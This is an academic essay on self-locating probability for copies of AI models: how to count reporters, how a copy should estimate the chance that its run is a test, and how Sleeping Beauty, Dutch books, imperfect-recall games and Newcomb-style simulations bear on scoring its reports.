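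Beckmann and Butlin would count two reporters if a different model took over partway through a conversation. As a model reads and writes, it stores vectors for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them in later computations. A different model can't use these vectors and has to build its own by reading the transcript from the beginning. In their example, a model that needs a rhyme for "grab it" already represents "rabbit" before it starts the line. If another model takes over after "His hunger", it receives those two words but not the plan to use "rabbit", and might end the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore favour counting virtual instances, each of which is one model running in one conversation on whatever hardware.

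The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that too little connects one computation to the next for anything to persist through a conversation. He considers only physical implementations of a model and single forward passes (the computations that each process one token) plausible candidates for consciousness. Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch has overlooked the stored vectors.

Beckmann and Butlin also propose two views based on personas, the characters that a model adopts. On the first view, a conversation contains two reporters if a user tricks a helpful assistant into behaving like a villain halfway through. On the second, all conversations in which the same model has the same persona belong to a single reporter. Both views require personas to be stable and clearly separate inside the model, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence for this preliminary.

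The counts can differ widely. Suppose a service handles 1,000 conversations, each with one 500-token reply. One model writes the first 200 tokens of every reply and a second model writes the remaining 300, both as a helpful assistant.

| What counts as one reporter | Number of reporters |
|---|---|
| A model | 2 |
| A model in one persona, across conversations | 2 |
| A conversation thread | 1,000 |
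| A virtual instance | 2,000 |
| A forward pass | at least 500,000 |

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested models for a functional self, meaning an ability to tell material from one's own role apart from material from other sources. They placed the same text in a conversation as a message from the assistant, the user or the system, and found that 13 of 25 open-weight models represented the assistant's version distinctively. Seven of the 13 could also identify it as their own when asked who wrote it, and no model without the distinctive representation could. A self of this kind belongs to a role within one conversation, so it suggests counting conversations, at least for models that have such a self. But it can't decide between Chalmers's count and Beckmann and Butlin's. The seven models identified the assistant's messages as their own even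 though the researchers had written them, so a model might do the same with the words of another model that it had replaced.

Training can change which copies a model counts as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to, then told them about an identical deployment elsewhere and asked whether it was them. Before this training, the models answered yes in fewer than 1% of responses. Versions trained to identify with their weights answered yes in 70%, and versions trained to identify with a single running process never did. The questions were multiple-choice and hypothetical, but the results suggest that a model's own count of its copies is a poor guide to the correct count.

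An evaluator who only wants to score reports can avoid most of the problem of counting copies by counting answers, regardless of what produced them. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) similarly considers counting basic computations instead of individuals, though that requires an estimate of how heavily people use the hardware. But a copy estimating the probability that it is in a test still has to decide how many reporters are in its position.

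### Two answers from the same evidence

A run is one session that gives one answer. Suppose an engineer makes 1,000 test runs with a certain text, and the number of real runs with exactly the same text is equally likely to be 1,000 or 99,000. A copy knows all this and must state the probability that its own run is a test.

Tests make up 1,000 of the 2,000 runs in the small world, or 50%, and 1,000 of the 100,000 runs in the large world, or 1%. If the copy keeps the two worlds equally likely and averages the shares, it gets

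½ × 50% + ½ × 1% = 25.5%.

If it weights each world by its number of runs, the small world has a weight of ½ × 2,000 = 1,000 and the large world ½ × 100,000 = 50,000. The probabilities of the two worlds become 1/51 and 50/51, and the answer is

1/51 × 50% + 50/51 × 1% = 1.96%,

or about 2.0%. The same figure comes from dividing the expected number of tests, 1,000, by the expected number of runs, 51,000.

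*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow 2024) gives the general formulas. Let T be the number of tests, N the total number of runs, and E the expected value. Averaging gives E(T/N), the expected fraction of runs that are tests, and weighting by count gives E(T)/E(N), the expected number of tests divided by the expected number of runs. These are the methods of the halfer and the thirder, respectively. By the weighting formula, they are also the best reports to choose in advance under average and total scoring, respectively.

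The count-weighted answer is very sensitive to unlikely worlds with huge numbers of runs. Suppose the copy adds a third possibility, with a 1% chance, that a popular app uses the text and only 1,000 of 100 million runs are tests. It lowers the probability of the other two worlds to 49.5% each. The count-weighted answer then falls from 2.0% to about 0.1%, while the averaged answer falls only from 25.5% to 25.2%. A copy that weights by count therefore needs a good estimate of how probable and how large the largest deployments are, but it is likely to have the least evidence about them.

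The choice of reporter matters only if it changes the relative weights. If all the runs are equally long, counting forward passes multiplies every number by the same factor, so the count-weighted answer is still 2.0%. But if the reporter is the model, each world contains one reporter, so weighting by the number of reporters leaves the worlds equally likely. The expected share of the model's runs that are tests is then 25.5%.

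Counts can depend on how a provider manages its servers. When a conversation moves to another server, the provider usually has the same model re-read the transcript there, which recreates almost exactly the same internal states. Beckmann and Butlin think the result could be seen as either a new virtual instance or the old one after an interruption. Suppose every real run moves once, just after the model has read the question, and no test run moves. If each re-reading counts as another reporter, the number of real reporters doubles. The count-weighted answer becomes 1.0% and the averaged answer 16.9%, though the text of the session is the same.

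### When the expected number of runs is infinite

*Ross on Sleeping Beauty* (Weatherson 2013) discusses a problem that Jacob Ross raised for count-weighting. Ross's "Generalised Thirder Principle" requires Beauty's credence in each hypothesis to be proportional to its chance multiplied by the number of times she would wake if it were true. She cannot meet this requirement in some cases where the expected number of wakings is infinite.

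A version with sessions works as follows. An engineer makes 1,000 test runs and tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, there are 1,000 × 2ⁿ real runs. The weight of that outcome is its probability times the total number of runs:

(1/2ⁿ) × (1,000 + 1,000 × 2ⁿ) = 1,000 + 1,000/2ⁿ.

Every possible n has a weight above 1,000, so the weights add up to infinity and the copy can't rescale them into probabilities that add up to 1. Averaging still works and gives about 24%.

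Total scoring also fails, because the expected number of real runs is infinite. Under the Brier score, any report above 0% has an infinite expected total penalty, so the best report is 0%, even though every possible world contains 1,000 tests. Under the logarithmic score, every report has an infinite expected total penalty, so none is better than another.

*Iterated Sleeping Beauty and Copied Minds* derives the same condition from a thought experiment in which a machine might keep restoring someone from a backup. Count-weighting gives that person a meaningful probability only if the expected number of further copies, which is the sum of the chances of each further restoration, is finite.

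One reply is that infinite expectations cause problems for everyone. *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* describes a Beauty sentenced to wake repeatedly in an unpleasant room. Two laboratories have each drawn a number of wakings from a distribution with an infinite expectation, and she has picked one of the laboratories. A judge offers to halve her sentence if she switches to the other, and she accepts. The judge then reveals the first laboratory's number and offers to let her go back there for twice that many wakings. She accepts again, since any finite sentence is better than an infinite expected one, and ends up with double her original sentence. The paper also argues that the case can't occur in our world, or in any world with a steady risk of death.

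Computing hardware is finite, so the expected number of runs is too. But the count-weighted answer then depends on how many tosses are possible. With a limit of 10 tosses, which allows about a million real runs, the answer is 8.3%. It falls to 4.5% with a limit of 20 (about a billion runs) and 3.1% with a limit of 30 (about a trillion). The averaged answer is about 24% in all three cases.

Weatherson tries to keep the answer of 1/3 for Sleeping Beauty without accepting Ross's general principle. If Tails leads to three wakings instead of two, the principle implies that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/4, but Weatherson's weaker premises also allow 1/5. So someone can accept 1/3 in the original problem without having to accept 2.0% in the example with 1,000 tests. But the weaker premises concern Beauty's first and last wakings, and it is hard to see how to apply them to sessions that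 run at the same time.

### What calibration could mean

Checking calibration does not settle whether copies should answer 2.0% or 25.5%, because the result depends on which world is actual. If the large world is actual, 1% of the runs are tests, so 2.0% is nearly calibrated and 25.5% is far off. If the small world is actual, half the runs are tests, so 25.5% is closer, although neither answer is close. An evaluator can learn which world is actual by counting the runs, but this does not show how copies that could not tell should have dealt with their uncertainty.

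Repeating the whole set-up would provide more data. Suppose an evaluator conducts 100 trials, tossing a coin in each to decide the number of real runs, and each outcome comes up 50 times.

| | Small worlds | Large worlds | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Runs | 100,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,100,000 |
| Share of tests | 50% | 1% | 2.0% |

If the evaluator pools all the answers, tests make up 2.0% of the runs, so the count-weighted answer is calibrated. If the evaluator instead averages each trial's share of tests, the result is 25.5%. Barlow finds the same difference between counting by weeks and counting by wakings when Sleeping Beauty goes through the experiment every week, and considers it unclear which frequency her credence should match.

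Pooling favours the count-weighted answer only with enough trials. With two trials, the expected share of tests in the pooled data is 13.7%, because there is a one-in-four chance that both worlds are small. With ten trials, it is 2.3%.

The choice between pooling and averaging is easy to overlook. An ordinary calibration chart gives every answer equal weight, so an engineer who draws one from the logs of several trials is pooling the trials.

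A real deployment also happens only once. A developer could treat each new model as a trial, but there would be few trials, and the numbers of runs would not come from a known distribution. Calibration data that could distinguish the two methods would have to come from an experiment that randomised the number of runs.

### What a developer could disclose

The simplest solution is for the developer to tell the copies how many test runs and real runs share their text. If a copy learns that there are 99,000 real runs and 1,000 test runs, both methods give a 1% probability that it is in a test run.

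A developer who wants to keep its traffic secret can disclose only the share of runs that are tests, provided that share is the same however many runs there are. If it is 2%, both methods give a copy a 2% probability that its run is a test. The developer could keep the share at 2% by adding one test for every 49 real runs as traffic grows. Disclosing the total is also enough if the total is fixed. With 100,000 runs, of which either 1,000 or 50,000 are tests with equal probability, both methods give 25.5%. Barlow proves that, excluding worlds without any copies, the two methods agree on every question about the world only if the total number of copies is certain. If only the share of tests is known, they agree about whether a run is a test, but not about how many runs there are.

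The disclosed share must be the proportion of tests among runs with the same evidence as the copy's, because the proportion in all traffic, or in a benchmark, may be very different. The statement that discloses the share is also part of that evidence. If it appears only in tests, it reveals that they are tests. If it appears in both tests and real runs, the developer has to count every test that contains it, including other people's. For example, if a developer has 1,000 tests and 49,000 real runs, it can truthfully state in all of them that 2% are tests. If an outside researcher then copies the statement into another 9,000 tests, the true share rises to 10,000 in 59,000, or about 17%. A copy that knows engineers sometimes put false statements in tests has a further reason to doubt the figure.

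A copy can't learn what to count from disclosed numbers either. Hao and Ho note that OpenAI's published specification for its models never identifies the entity that the model's "I" refers to, and that Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves the question open.

Finally, a developer could tell a run that it is a test. The run then knows its position, but the two methods give different probabilities for the two worlds. In the original example, both worlds contain 1,000 tests, so a copy that weights by count now considers them equally likely. A copy that averages had assigned 25% to being a test in the small world and 0.5% to being one in the large world. Once it learns that it is a test, it should be 98% sure that there are only 1,000 real runs.

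## How the reporter's way of deciding changes its report

A copy that has arrived at a credence, by counting copies or in some other way, still has to decide which number to report. If a developer fixes the report in advance, the copy's credence and decision theory don't affect it. If each copy chooses for itself, the report depends on both, and on whose scores the copy cares about. Sleeping Beauty is the simplest case in which all three matter.

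### What Beauty should report

Let c be Beauty's credence in Heads on waking, which is 1/3 if she is a thirder and 1/2 if she is a halfer. At each waking she states a probability h for Heads and receives a Brier score. Suppose first that she wants to minimize her total score.

If she is a causal decision theorist, she reasons that today's report can't affect her score on any other day. She can treat the other score as fixed and minimise

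c(1 − h)² + (1 − c)h²,

which is lowest at h = c. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she takes today's report as evidence that she gives the same report at her other waking after Tails. The Tails penalty then counts twice:

c(1 − h)² + (1 − c) × 2h².

This is lowest at h = c/(2 − c), which is 1/5 for a thirder and 1/3 for a halfer.

Now suppose she wants a low average score. After Tails, today's report makes up only half the average. A causal decision theorist therefore halves the Tails penalty and reports 2c/(1 + c), which is 1/2 for a thirder and 2/3 for a halfer. An evidential decision theorist expects her other report to change along with today's, so she counts the whole penalty and reports c.

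Finally, she may care only about the score of the report she is giving now. Her other waking then doesn't affect the calculation under either decision theory, so she reports her credence.

| Beauty | Wants a low total | Wants a low average | Cares only about this report's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Causal halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Evidential thirder | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
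| Evidential halfer | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Other proper scoring rules lead to the same reports, since only the weights matter. A report of 1/3 could come from a thirder of either kind or from an evidential halfer. Even an evaluator who knows that Beauty wants a low total can't tell whether 1/3 comes from a causal thirder or an evidential halfer. The reports spread further apart with more copies. Suppose the coin decides between one copy and 1,000. An evidential thirder who wants a low total then gives the one-copy world a probability of about one in a million, while a causal halfer who wants a low average gives that world 99.9%.

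Causal thirders and evidential halfers give exactly the report that is best as judged in advance, which is 1/3 under total scoring and 1/2 under average scoring. Evidential thirders and causal halfers do not. Under total scoring, the extra waking after Tails should count once. A causal thirder counts it in her credence, and an evidential halfer counts it when she works out the consequences of her report. An evidential thirder counts it twice, once in each of these steps, and a causal halfer doesn't count it at all.

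An evaluator who wants to learn the credence itself needs a reporter that cares only about its own score. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2015) imagines a "myopic" Beauty, who receives chocolate as soon as she acts and has no interest in other days. Her actions should then match her beliefs, though Conitzer adds that such strong assumptions leave little room for informative examples. Paying for each report separately isn't enough to make a reporter myopic. If the payments for Beauty's two wakings go into one bank account and she cares about the balance, she will want a low total penalty however the evaluator divides the payments.

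### Hitchcock's bets and the replies

Philosophers found the same pairings of credence and decision theory by studying bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Being open to one is usually taken as a sign of irrationality, but Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, stresses that the victim must know the terms for this to hold. Suppose you think rain tomorrow is 50% likely, so you would pay $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, or for one that pays $10 if it stays dry. A seller who knows tomorrow's weather can always sell you the losing ticket, but you would lose because you didn't know about the scheme, not because your credence was faulty.

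This condition rules out an early argument against thirders, due to Halpern. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins $15 on Heads and loses $15 on Tails. On waking, she accepts one that loses $20 on Heads and wins $10 on Tails, which a thirder considers fair. She seems certain to lose $5 overall. But if the bookmaker offers the second bet only on Monday, and Beauty knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in Heads then rises to 1/2, so she refuses. If he offers it at every waking, she wins it twice after Tails and finishes $5 ahead.

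Christopher Hitchcock avoided the problem in 2004 by having the bookmaker sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty, with the same memory loss, so that the bookmaker never knows more than she does. The bookmaker sells her one bet on Sunday and another each time they wake.

| Hitchcock's bets | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Monday | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday | no bet | −10 |
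| Total | −5 | −5 |

A causal halfer considers both bets fair, so she will accept them if each includes a tiny bonus, and she then loses about 5 however the coin lands.

Arntzenius had anticipated the reply two years earlier by comparing Beauty's two wakings to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory realises that if she accepts the waking bet, she accepts it twice after Tails, so she values it at ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5 and turns it down. Hitchcock's bets therefore count against halfers only if they are also causal decision theorists.

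Briggs then built a Dutch book against evidential thirders. The Sunday bet wins 15 on Heads and loses 15 on Tails, and the waking bet loses 20 on Heads and wins 5 on Tails. An evidential thirder expects to win the waking bet twice after Tails, so she values it at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0 and accepts it if a tiny bonus is added. She loses about 5 however the coin lands.

Briggs also offers a proof that the remaining two combinations are safe from Dutch books. Let X be what a bet pays at each waking in a given world, N the number of wakings in that world, and p the world's probability before the extra wakings are taken into account. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer both accept a bet if the sum of p × N × X over all worlds is positive. The thirder gets the factor N from her credence, and the halfer gets it from the repeated payoff. Both therefore bet like someone who makes one bet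 in each world at N times the stakes. It was already known that no Dutch book works against such a person if she updates her credences in the standard way. Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

Armstrong objects that these arguments rely on an unstated assumption about how much each copy values the others. In Hitchcock's bets, for example, the loss after Tails depends on adding the Monday and Tuesday bets together. If Beauty instead cares about the Sunday bet plus the *average* result of her waking bets, Tails leaves her 15 − 10 = 5 ahead, so she faces no certain loss.

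Halfers still use Arntzenius's response. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the answer of 1/2 against Hitchcock by arguing that causal decision theory isn't suited to the Sleeping Beauty problem. But a halfer who switches to evidential decision theory faces a different set of bets.

### A Dutch book against evidential reasoners

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) changes the experiment so that Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. As before, on Tuesday she does not remember waking on Monday. One fair coin decides whether her room on Monday is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

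Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three of the four equally likely sequences remain possible: white then grey, white then black, and black then white. Each contains exactly one waking in a white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each has a probability of 1/3. So the probability that the second coin landed on "opposite" is 2/3. The same reasoning applies if she wakes in a black room.

The bookmaker sells her a bet on the second coin before the experiment, and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room.

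| Conitzer's bets | Second coin lands "grey" | Second coin lands "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | +22 | −20 |
| First white or black room | −24 | +9 |
| Second white or black room | no bet | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Everyone accepts the first bet, which has an expected gain of 1. In a white room, a causal decision theorist values the second bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it. An evidential decision theorist reasons that the colour should not affect her choice, so if she accepts here she also accepts in a black room. She values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4 and accepts. Accepting both bets guarantees her a loss of 2, whether she is a halfer or a thirder.

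Her mistake comes from a biased selection of cases. She counts the gains from accepting bets in black rooms but none of the losses, because those bets lose her money only if the sequence is black then grey, and the white walls have already ruled that sequence out. Briggs's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes Beauty has the same information at every waking.

The same thing happens with scores. Suppose that Beauty reports the probability of "opposite" in every white or black room and wants a low total Brier score. The best report in advance is 2/3, and a causal decision theorist gives it. An evidential decision theorist starts with a credence of 2/3, counts the "opposite" penalty twice, and reports

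(2/3 × 2) / (2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1) = 80%.

Evidential halfers give the best report in advance when all the copies look alike, but they might not when the copies differ in an irrelevant detail, such as wall colour or a random serial number.

An evidential decision theorist could avoid the loss by refusing to treat her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black room. Conitzer finds this implausible, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right. And if a neurologist had told Beauty that the colour of the room doesn't influence her decisions, she could hardly deny that her choice in one room is evidence about her choice in the other.

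The bets also guarantee a loss when no one's memory is erased. Conitzer describes two Beauties who are psychological twins, one of whom wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black. They share an account and can't communicate. Each assumes the other will choose as she does, and together they lose 2 for certain. Conitzer accepts that a sure loss by two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a sure loss by one, since two rational people in a prisoner's dilemma can both do worse than they might have. But unlike the prisoners, the twins have the same goal, which is to grow their shared account.

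### When good payoffs are evidence of good beliefs

All these arguments judge a belief by how well the agent who holds it does. James R. Shaw and others have tried the same approach with more complicated games. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer shows how this approach can mislead.

In Shaw's game, Beauty wakes once after Heads and four times after Tails, and presses Left or Right each time. After Heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. After Tails, she gets a single payment for all four days, which is $100 if she always presses Left and $200 if she always presses Right. If she mixes the two, she gets $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right on Monday. A causal thirder has a credence of 1/5 in Heads, 1/5 in Tails and Monday, and 3/5 in Tails and a later day. If she assumes that she presses Left on all other days, she expects $160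 from Left and $180 from Right. If she assumes that she presses Right on all other days, she expects $180 and $200. She therefore always presses Right and gets $200, though always pressing Left would have paid $250 on average. Shaw took this as evidence against thirders.

Conitzer replies with a game called Three Awakenings, which has no coin. Beauty wakes on three days, and her payment depends on how often she presses Right.

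| Times she presses Right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $200 | $300 | $0 | $100 |

A causal Beauty who assumes that her choices on the other two days match each other should press Right. If she presses Left on those days, pressing Right today raises the payment from $200 to $300. If she presses Right on those days, it raises the payment from $0 to $100. So she presses Right every time and gets $100, although she would have gotten $200 by always pressing Left. Her beliefs can't be the cause, since everyone agrees that each day has a probability of 1/3.

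A false belief can even earn her more money, so a higher payoff doesn't show that her credence is correct. Suppose a biased coin gives a 99% chance of this game and a 1% chance of one in which each press of Left pays $100. A Beauty with the right probabilities still always presses Right and gets $99 on average. One who swaps the two probabilities always presses Left and gets $201 on average.

The trouble is that the effect of each choice depends on the others, and Beauty can't coordinate them. Conitzer therefore defines a class of *additive* games, which satisfy two conditions:

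1. Beauty's actions have no effect on how often she wakes or on what she knows at later wakings.
2. Changing her action at one waking changes the final payment by the same amount whatever she does at the others.

Conitzer proves that in every additive game, a causal thirder maximises her expected payment as judged in advance, while a causal halfer sometimes doesn't. The proof splits the payment into a contribution from each waking. Judged in advance, each contribution is weighted by the probability of the coin result that leads to that waking. A thirder's credence that she is at a particular waking, among those she can't tell apart, is proportional to the same probability. So when she chooses the action that looks best to her, she maximises the same sum, multiplied by a constant. A halfer divides a world's probability among its wakings, so she gives too little weight to each waking in a world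 that has many.

For example, suppose that pressing Left pays 3 at a Heads waking and pressing Right pays 2 at each of the two Tails wakings. A causal halfer expects 1.5 from Left and 1 from Right, so she presses Left. But in advance, always pressing Right is the better policy, because it is worth ½ × 2 × 2 = 2, while always pressing Left is worth ½ × 3 = 1.5. If the payment for Left rises to 5, always pressing Left becomes better in advance, at 2.5 against 2. But an evidential thirder expects 1/3 × 5 ≈ 1.67 from Left and 2/3 × 2 × 2 ≈ 2.67 from Right, so she presses Right.

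Total scoring is an additive game, because each report adds its own penalty and changes nothing else. Average scoring is also additive when the coin alone decides the number of copies. Conitzer's theorem therefore guarantees that, under both rules, causal thirders give the report that is best as judged in advance, even when their copies can see different serial numbers. The guarantee would no longer hold if there were a bonus that depended on how many copies agree, because each report could then change the other copies' scores.

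Conitzer doesn't think the theorem settles the Sleeping Beauty problem. A halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she should maximise her expected payment according to her present beliefs, whatever would have seemed best on Sunday.

### Games for players who forget

Game theorists met the same difficulty before philosophers began debating Sleeping Beauty. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes an absent-minded driver heading home on a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, the second leads home, worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. At an exit, the driver can't tell whether he has already passed one.

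If the driver can't randomise, his best plan is to keep driving and sleep at the motel. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks there is an even chance it is the second, so leaving the highway seems worth 2. He then wants to abandon his plan, although he has learned nothing he didn't expect.

The conflict remains even if he can randomise. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, the plan has an expected value of 4p(1 − p) + p², which peaks at 4/3 when p = 2/3. On this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so when he finds himself at an exit, he should be 60% confident that it is the first. If he then reconsiders p, assuming he'll use the new value at both exits, his best choice seems to be 1/3. Like the evidential thirder, he has counted the second exit twice, once in his credence and once in the consequences of his choice.

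Piccione and Rubinstein show that the plan is stable if he treats his other decision as fixed. If this is the first exit, driving on is worth 2, because he will leave at the next one a third of the time. If it is the second, driving on is worth 1. The expected value of driving on is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Leaving is also worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

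Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, extend this analysis to every game with one forgetful player. They give AI systems as a reason to study such games, since many instances may run the same code without sharing information, and another agent may simulate a system to check whether it is trustworthy. They compare two kinds of equilibrium, meaning a policy that the player has no reason to change while carrying it out:

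- **Causal decision theory with generalised thirding.** The player's credence in being at a given position is the probability of reaching it, divided by the expected number of visits to all the positions that look the same. She considers changing only her present action.
- **Evidential decision theory with generalised double halving.** The player assigns probabilities to whole histories of the game, without giving a history extra weight because it contains more visits. She considers changing her action at every position that looks the same.

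The policy judged best in advance is always an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is also a causal one. Neither implication holds in reverse, so a player can be in equilibrium and still do badly.

Three Awakenings illustrates this if Beauty can randomise. If she presses Right with probability p each time, her expected payment in dollars is

200 + 300p − 1,200p² + 800p³.

The maximum is about $221, when p is about 15%. Always pressing Right pays only $100, but it is a causal equilibrium because a single switch to Left would reduce the payment to zero. It isn't an evidential equilibrium, because an evidential Beauty considers changing all three choices together.

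Tewolde and colleagues prove that the causal equilibria are exactly the policies that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. A policy can satisfy these without being the best. For example, it may be only a local maximum. In an additive game, the expected payment is a sum of terms that each depend on one choice, so every causal equilibrium is as good as the best policy chosen in advance. In general, finding the best policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every game.

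### Deciding without a probability

If these authors judge each combination of beliefs and decision theory against the policy that is best in advance, an agent might as well aim for that policy directly. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that AI systems and teams should judge each action by its effect on expected utility as calculated before the game began, even if they can change only their present action. This also avoids a technical problem, because a player who judges actions from her present position would need beliefs about where she is even in situations that her own policy makes impossible.

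Armstrong goes further and proposes an "anthropic decision theory" that doesn't use self-locating probabilities. An agent needs only the probabilities an outsider would assign to the possible worlds, its own preferences, and the fact that its copies will choose as it does. It then picks the action that would be best if every copy took it. Armstrong presents this as a practical proposal and doesn't claim it is the ideal decision theory.

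The theory also covers non-identical agents, through what Armstrong calls self-confirming linkings. These are beliefs about how the agents' decisions are related that become true if the agents hold them. For example, sessions with different serial numbers might all believe that they will give the same report, and choose the report that is best for the group. In Conitzer's white room, a Beauty who reasons this way refuses the second bet, which loses an average of 3 when judged before she sees any walls.

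Much then depends on preferences. Armstrong distinguishes a Beauty who serves some outside cause, one who wants the greatest total welfare, one who wants the greatest average, and one who is selfish. Identical copies may want different things if their preferences contain words such as "my", just as two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" may fight on opposite sides.

A report may therefore contain no self-locating credence. A copy that follows Armstrong's theory reports 1/3 for Heads if it wants a low total score and 1/2 if it wants a low average, without estimating how likely it is that the coin landed Heads given that it is awake. Asking a copy to care only about its own score makes other reporters state their credence, but it may not work here. Armstrong points out that selfishness has no single clear meaning once copying is possible, and that two ways of defining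 it lead to different decisions, so his theory gives no unique answer for a selfish copy.

### Predictions that may count as copies

A copy can be less than a full run of a system. In Newcomb's problem, an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should take only the opaque box, because people who do so tend to find the million. Causal decision theorists favor taking both, because the choice can't change what is already inside.

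Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, develop an argument that even a causal decision theorist might take one box. Perhaps the predictor works by simulating the agent, in which case the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. If it is, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put in the million. With a credence of one half in each possibility, and if the simulation cares about the real agent's money, taking one box is better by

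½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

They also consider a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. Such a predictor could toss a fair coin. After Heads, it fills the opaque box with probability 1/2. After Tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty because the agent chooses once after Heads and twice after Tails. A halfer's credence that it is the simulation is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and a thirder's is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

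Causal halfers and causal thirders both take one box when the transparent box contains $1,000, but they disagree when it contains $400,000. Taking one box is then better when judged in advance, since it is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $250,000 + $400,000 = $650,000. A causal thirder also takes one box, because 1/3 × $1,000,000 is more than 2/3 × $400,000. A causal halfer takes both, because 1/4 × $1,000,000 is less than 3/4 × $400,000.

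Many predictors and imitators depend on an agent in more complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues describe Dorothea, who faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora must choose twice, with no memory of the first occasion, and tends to behave like Dorothea but less decisively. For one version of this tendency, Dorothea can model each of Theodora's choices as the result of three simulations of Dorothea. Theodora follows the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise does the opposite. Since there are six simulations and one real Dorothea, by thirder reasoning she should have a credence of 1/7 that she is the real one.

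Exact models of this kind exist only when the other party's behaviour is a suitable polynomial function of the agent's own probabilities. Cooper and colleagues extend the approach to other smooth relationships and show that causal decision theory still allows the best policy to choose in advance. This result can fail if the relationship has sudden jumps, and in some such cases no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes causal decision theory compatible with that policy.

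The details of the simulation affect the agent's credence, but not which policies causal decision theory allows. The 75% predictor could instead simulate the agent every time, then toss a coin to decide whether to use the result or fill the box at random. An outside observer would see the same pattern of predictions, and a causal thirder would make the same choices, but the thirder's credence that it is the simulation would be 1/2 instead of 1/3.

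## The dispute over which probability is correct

An evaluator who wants to mark a copy's self-locating credence as right or wrong needs an account of what the copy ought to believe, and philosophers disagree about that even in the Sleeping Beauty problem. The evaluator can't judge the credence by the copy's choices, because a thirder who faces the 75% predictor makes the same choices whether its credence in being the simulation is 1/3 or 1/2.

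Halfers all say that Beauty should give Heads a credence of 1/2 when she wakes, but they disagree about what her credence should be if someone then tells her that it is Monday. Lewisian halfers, who follow a 2001 paper by David Lewis, say that it should rise to 2/3, because she has ruled out one of the two Tails wakings. Double halfers say that it should stay at 1/2. Steadfast halfers agree with double halfers, but only because they think she should have been certain all along that it was Monday.

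| Position | Heads, on waking | Monday, on waking | Heads, after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewisian halfer | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | usually 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Steadfast halfer | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

### Three principles in conflict

Barlow, a mathematician, compares these positions using the standard axioms of probability. Each possible outcome is a pair of a coin result and a day. When Beauty wakes, she must divide her credence among three pairs: a for Heads and Monday, b for Tails and Monday, and 1 − a − b for Tails and Tuesday. Three reasonable-sounding principles each give an equation:

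1. Indifference: if Beauty learned that the coin had landed Tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely. So b = 1 − a − b, or a + 2b = 1.
2. Equivalent information: if she learned that it was Monday, she should give Heads the same probability as an outside observer with the same information, which is 1/2. So a = b.
3. The principal principle: her credence in Heads should match the known chance that a fair coin lands heads. So a = 1/2.

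Any two of these equations fix a and b, and each pair leads to a different position. Indifference and equivalent information give a = b = 1/3, the thirder's answer. Indifference and the principal principle give a = 1/2 and b = 1/4, which is Lewisian halfing. Equivalent information and the principal principle give a = b = 1/2, the steadfast halfer's answer, which assigns Tuesday a probability of zero. No values satisfy all three equations, so double halfers who want to keep every principle have to change the definition of conditional probability. Barlow objects that their proposed replacements have bad mathematical properties.

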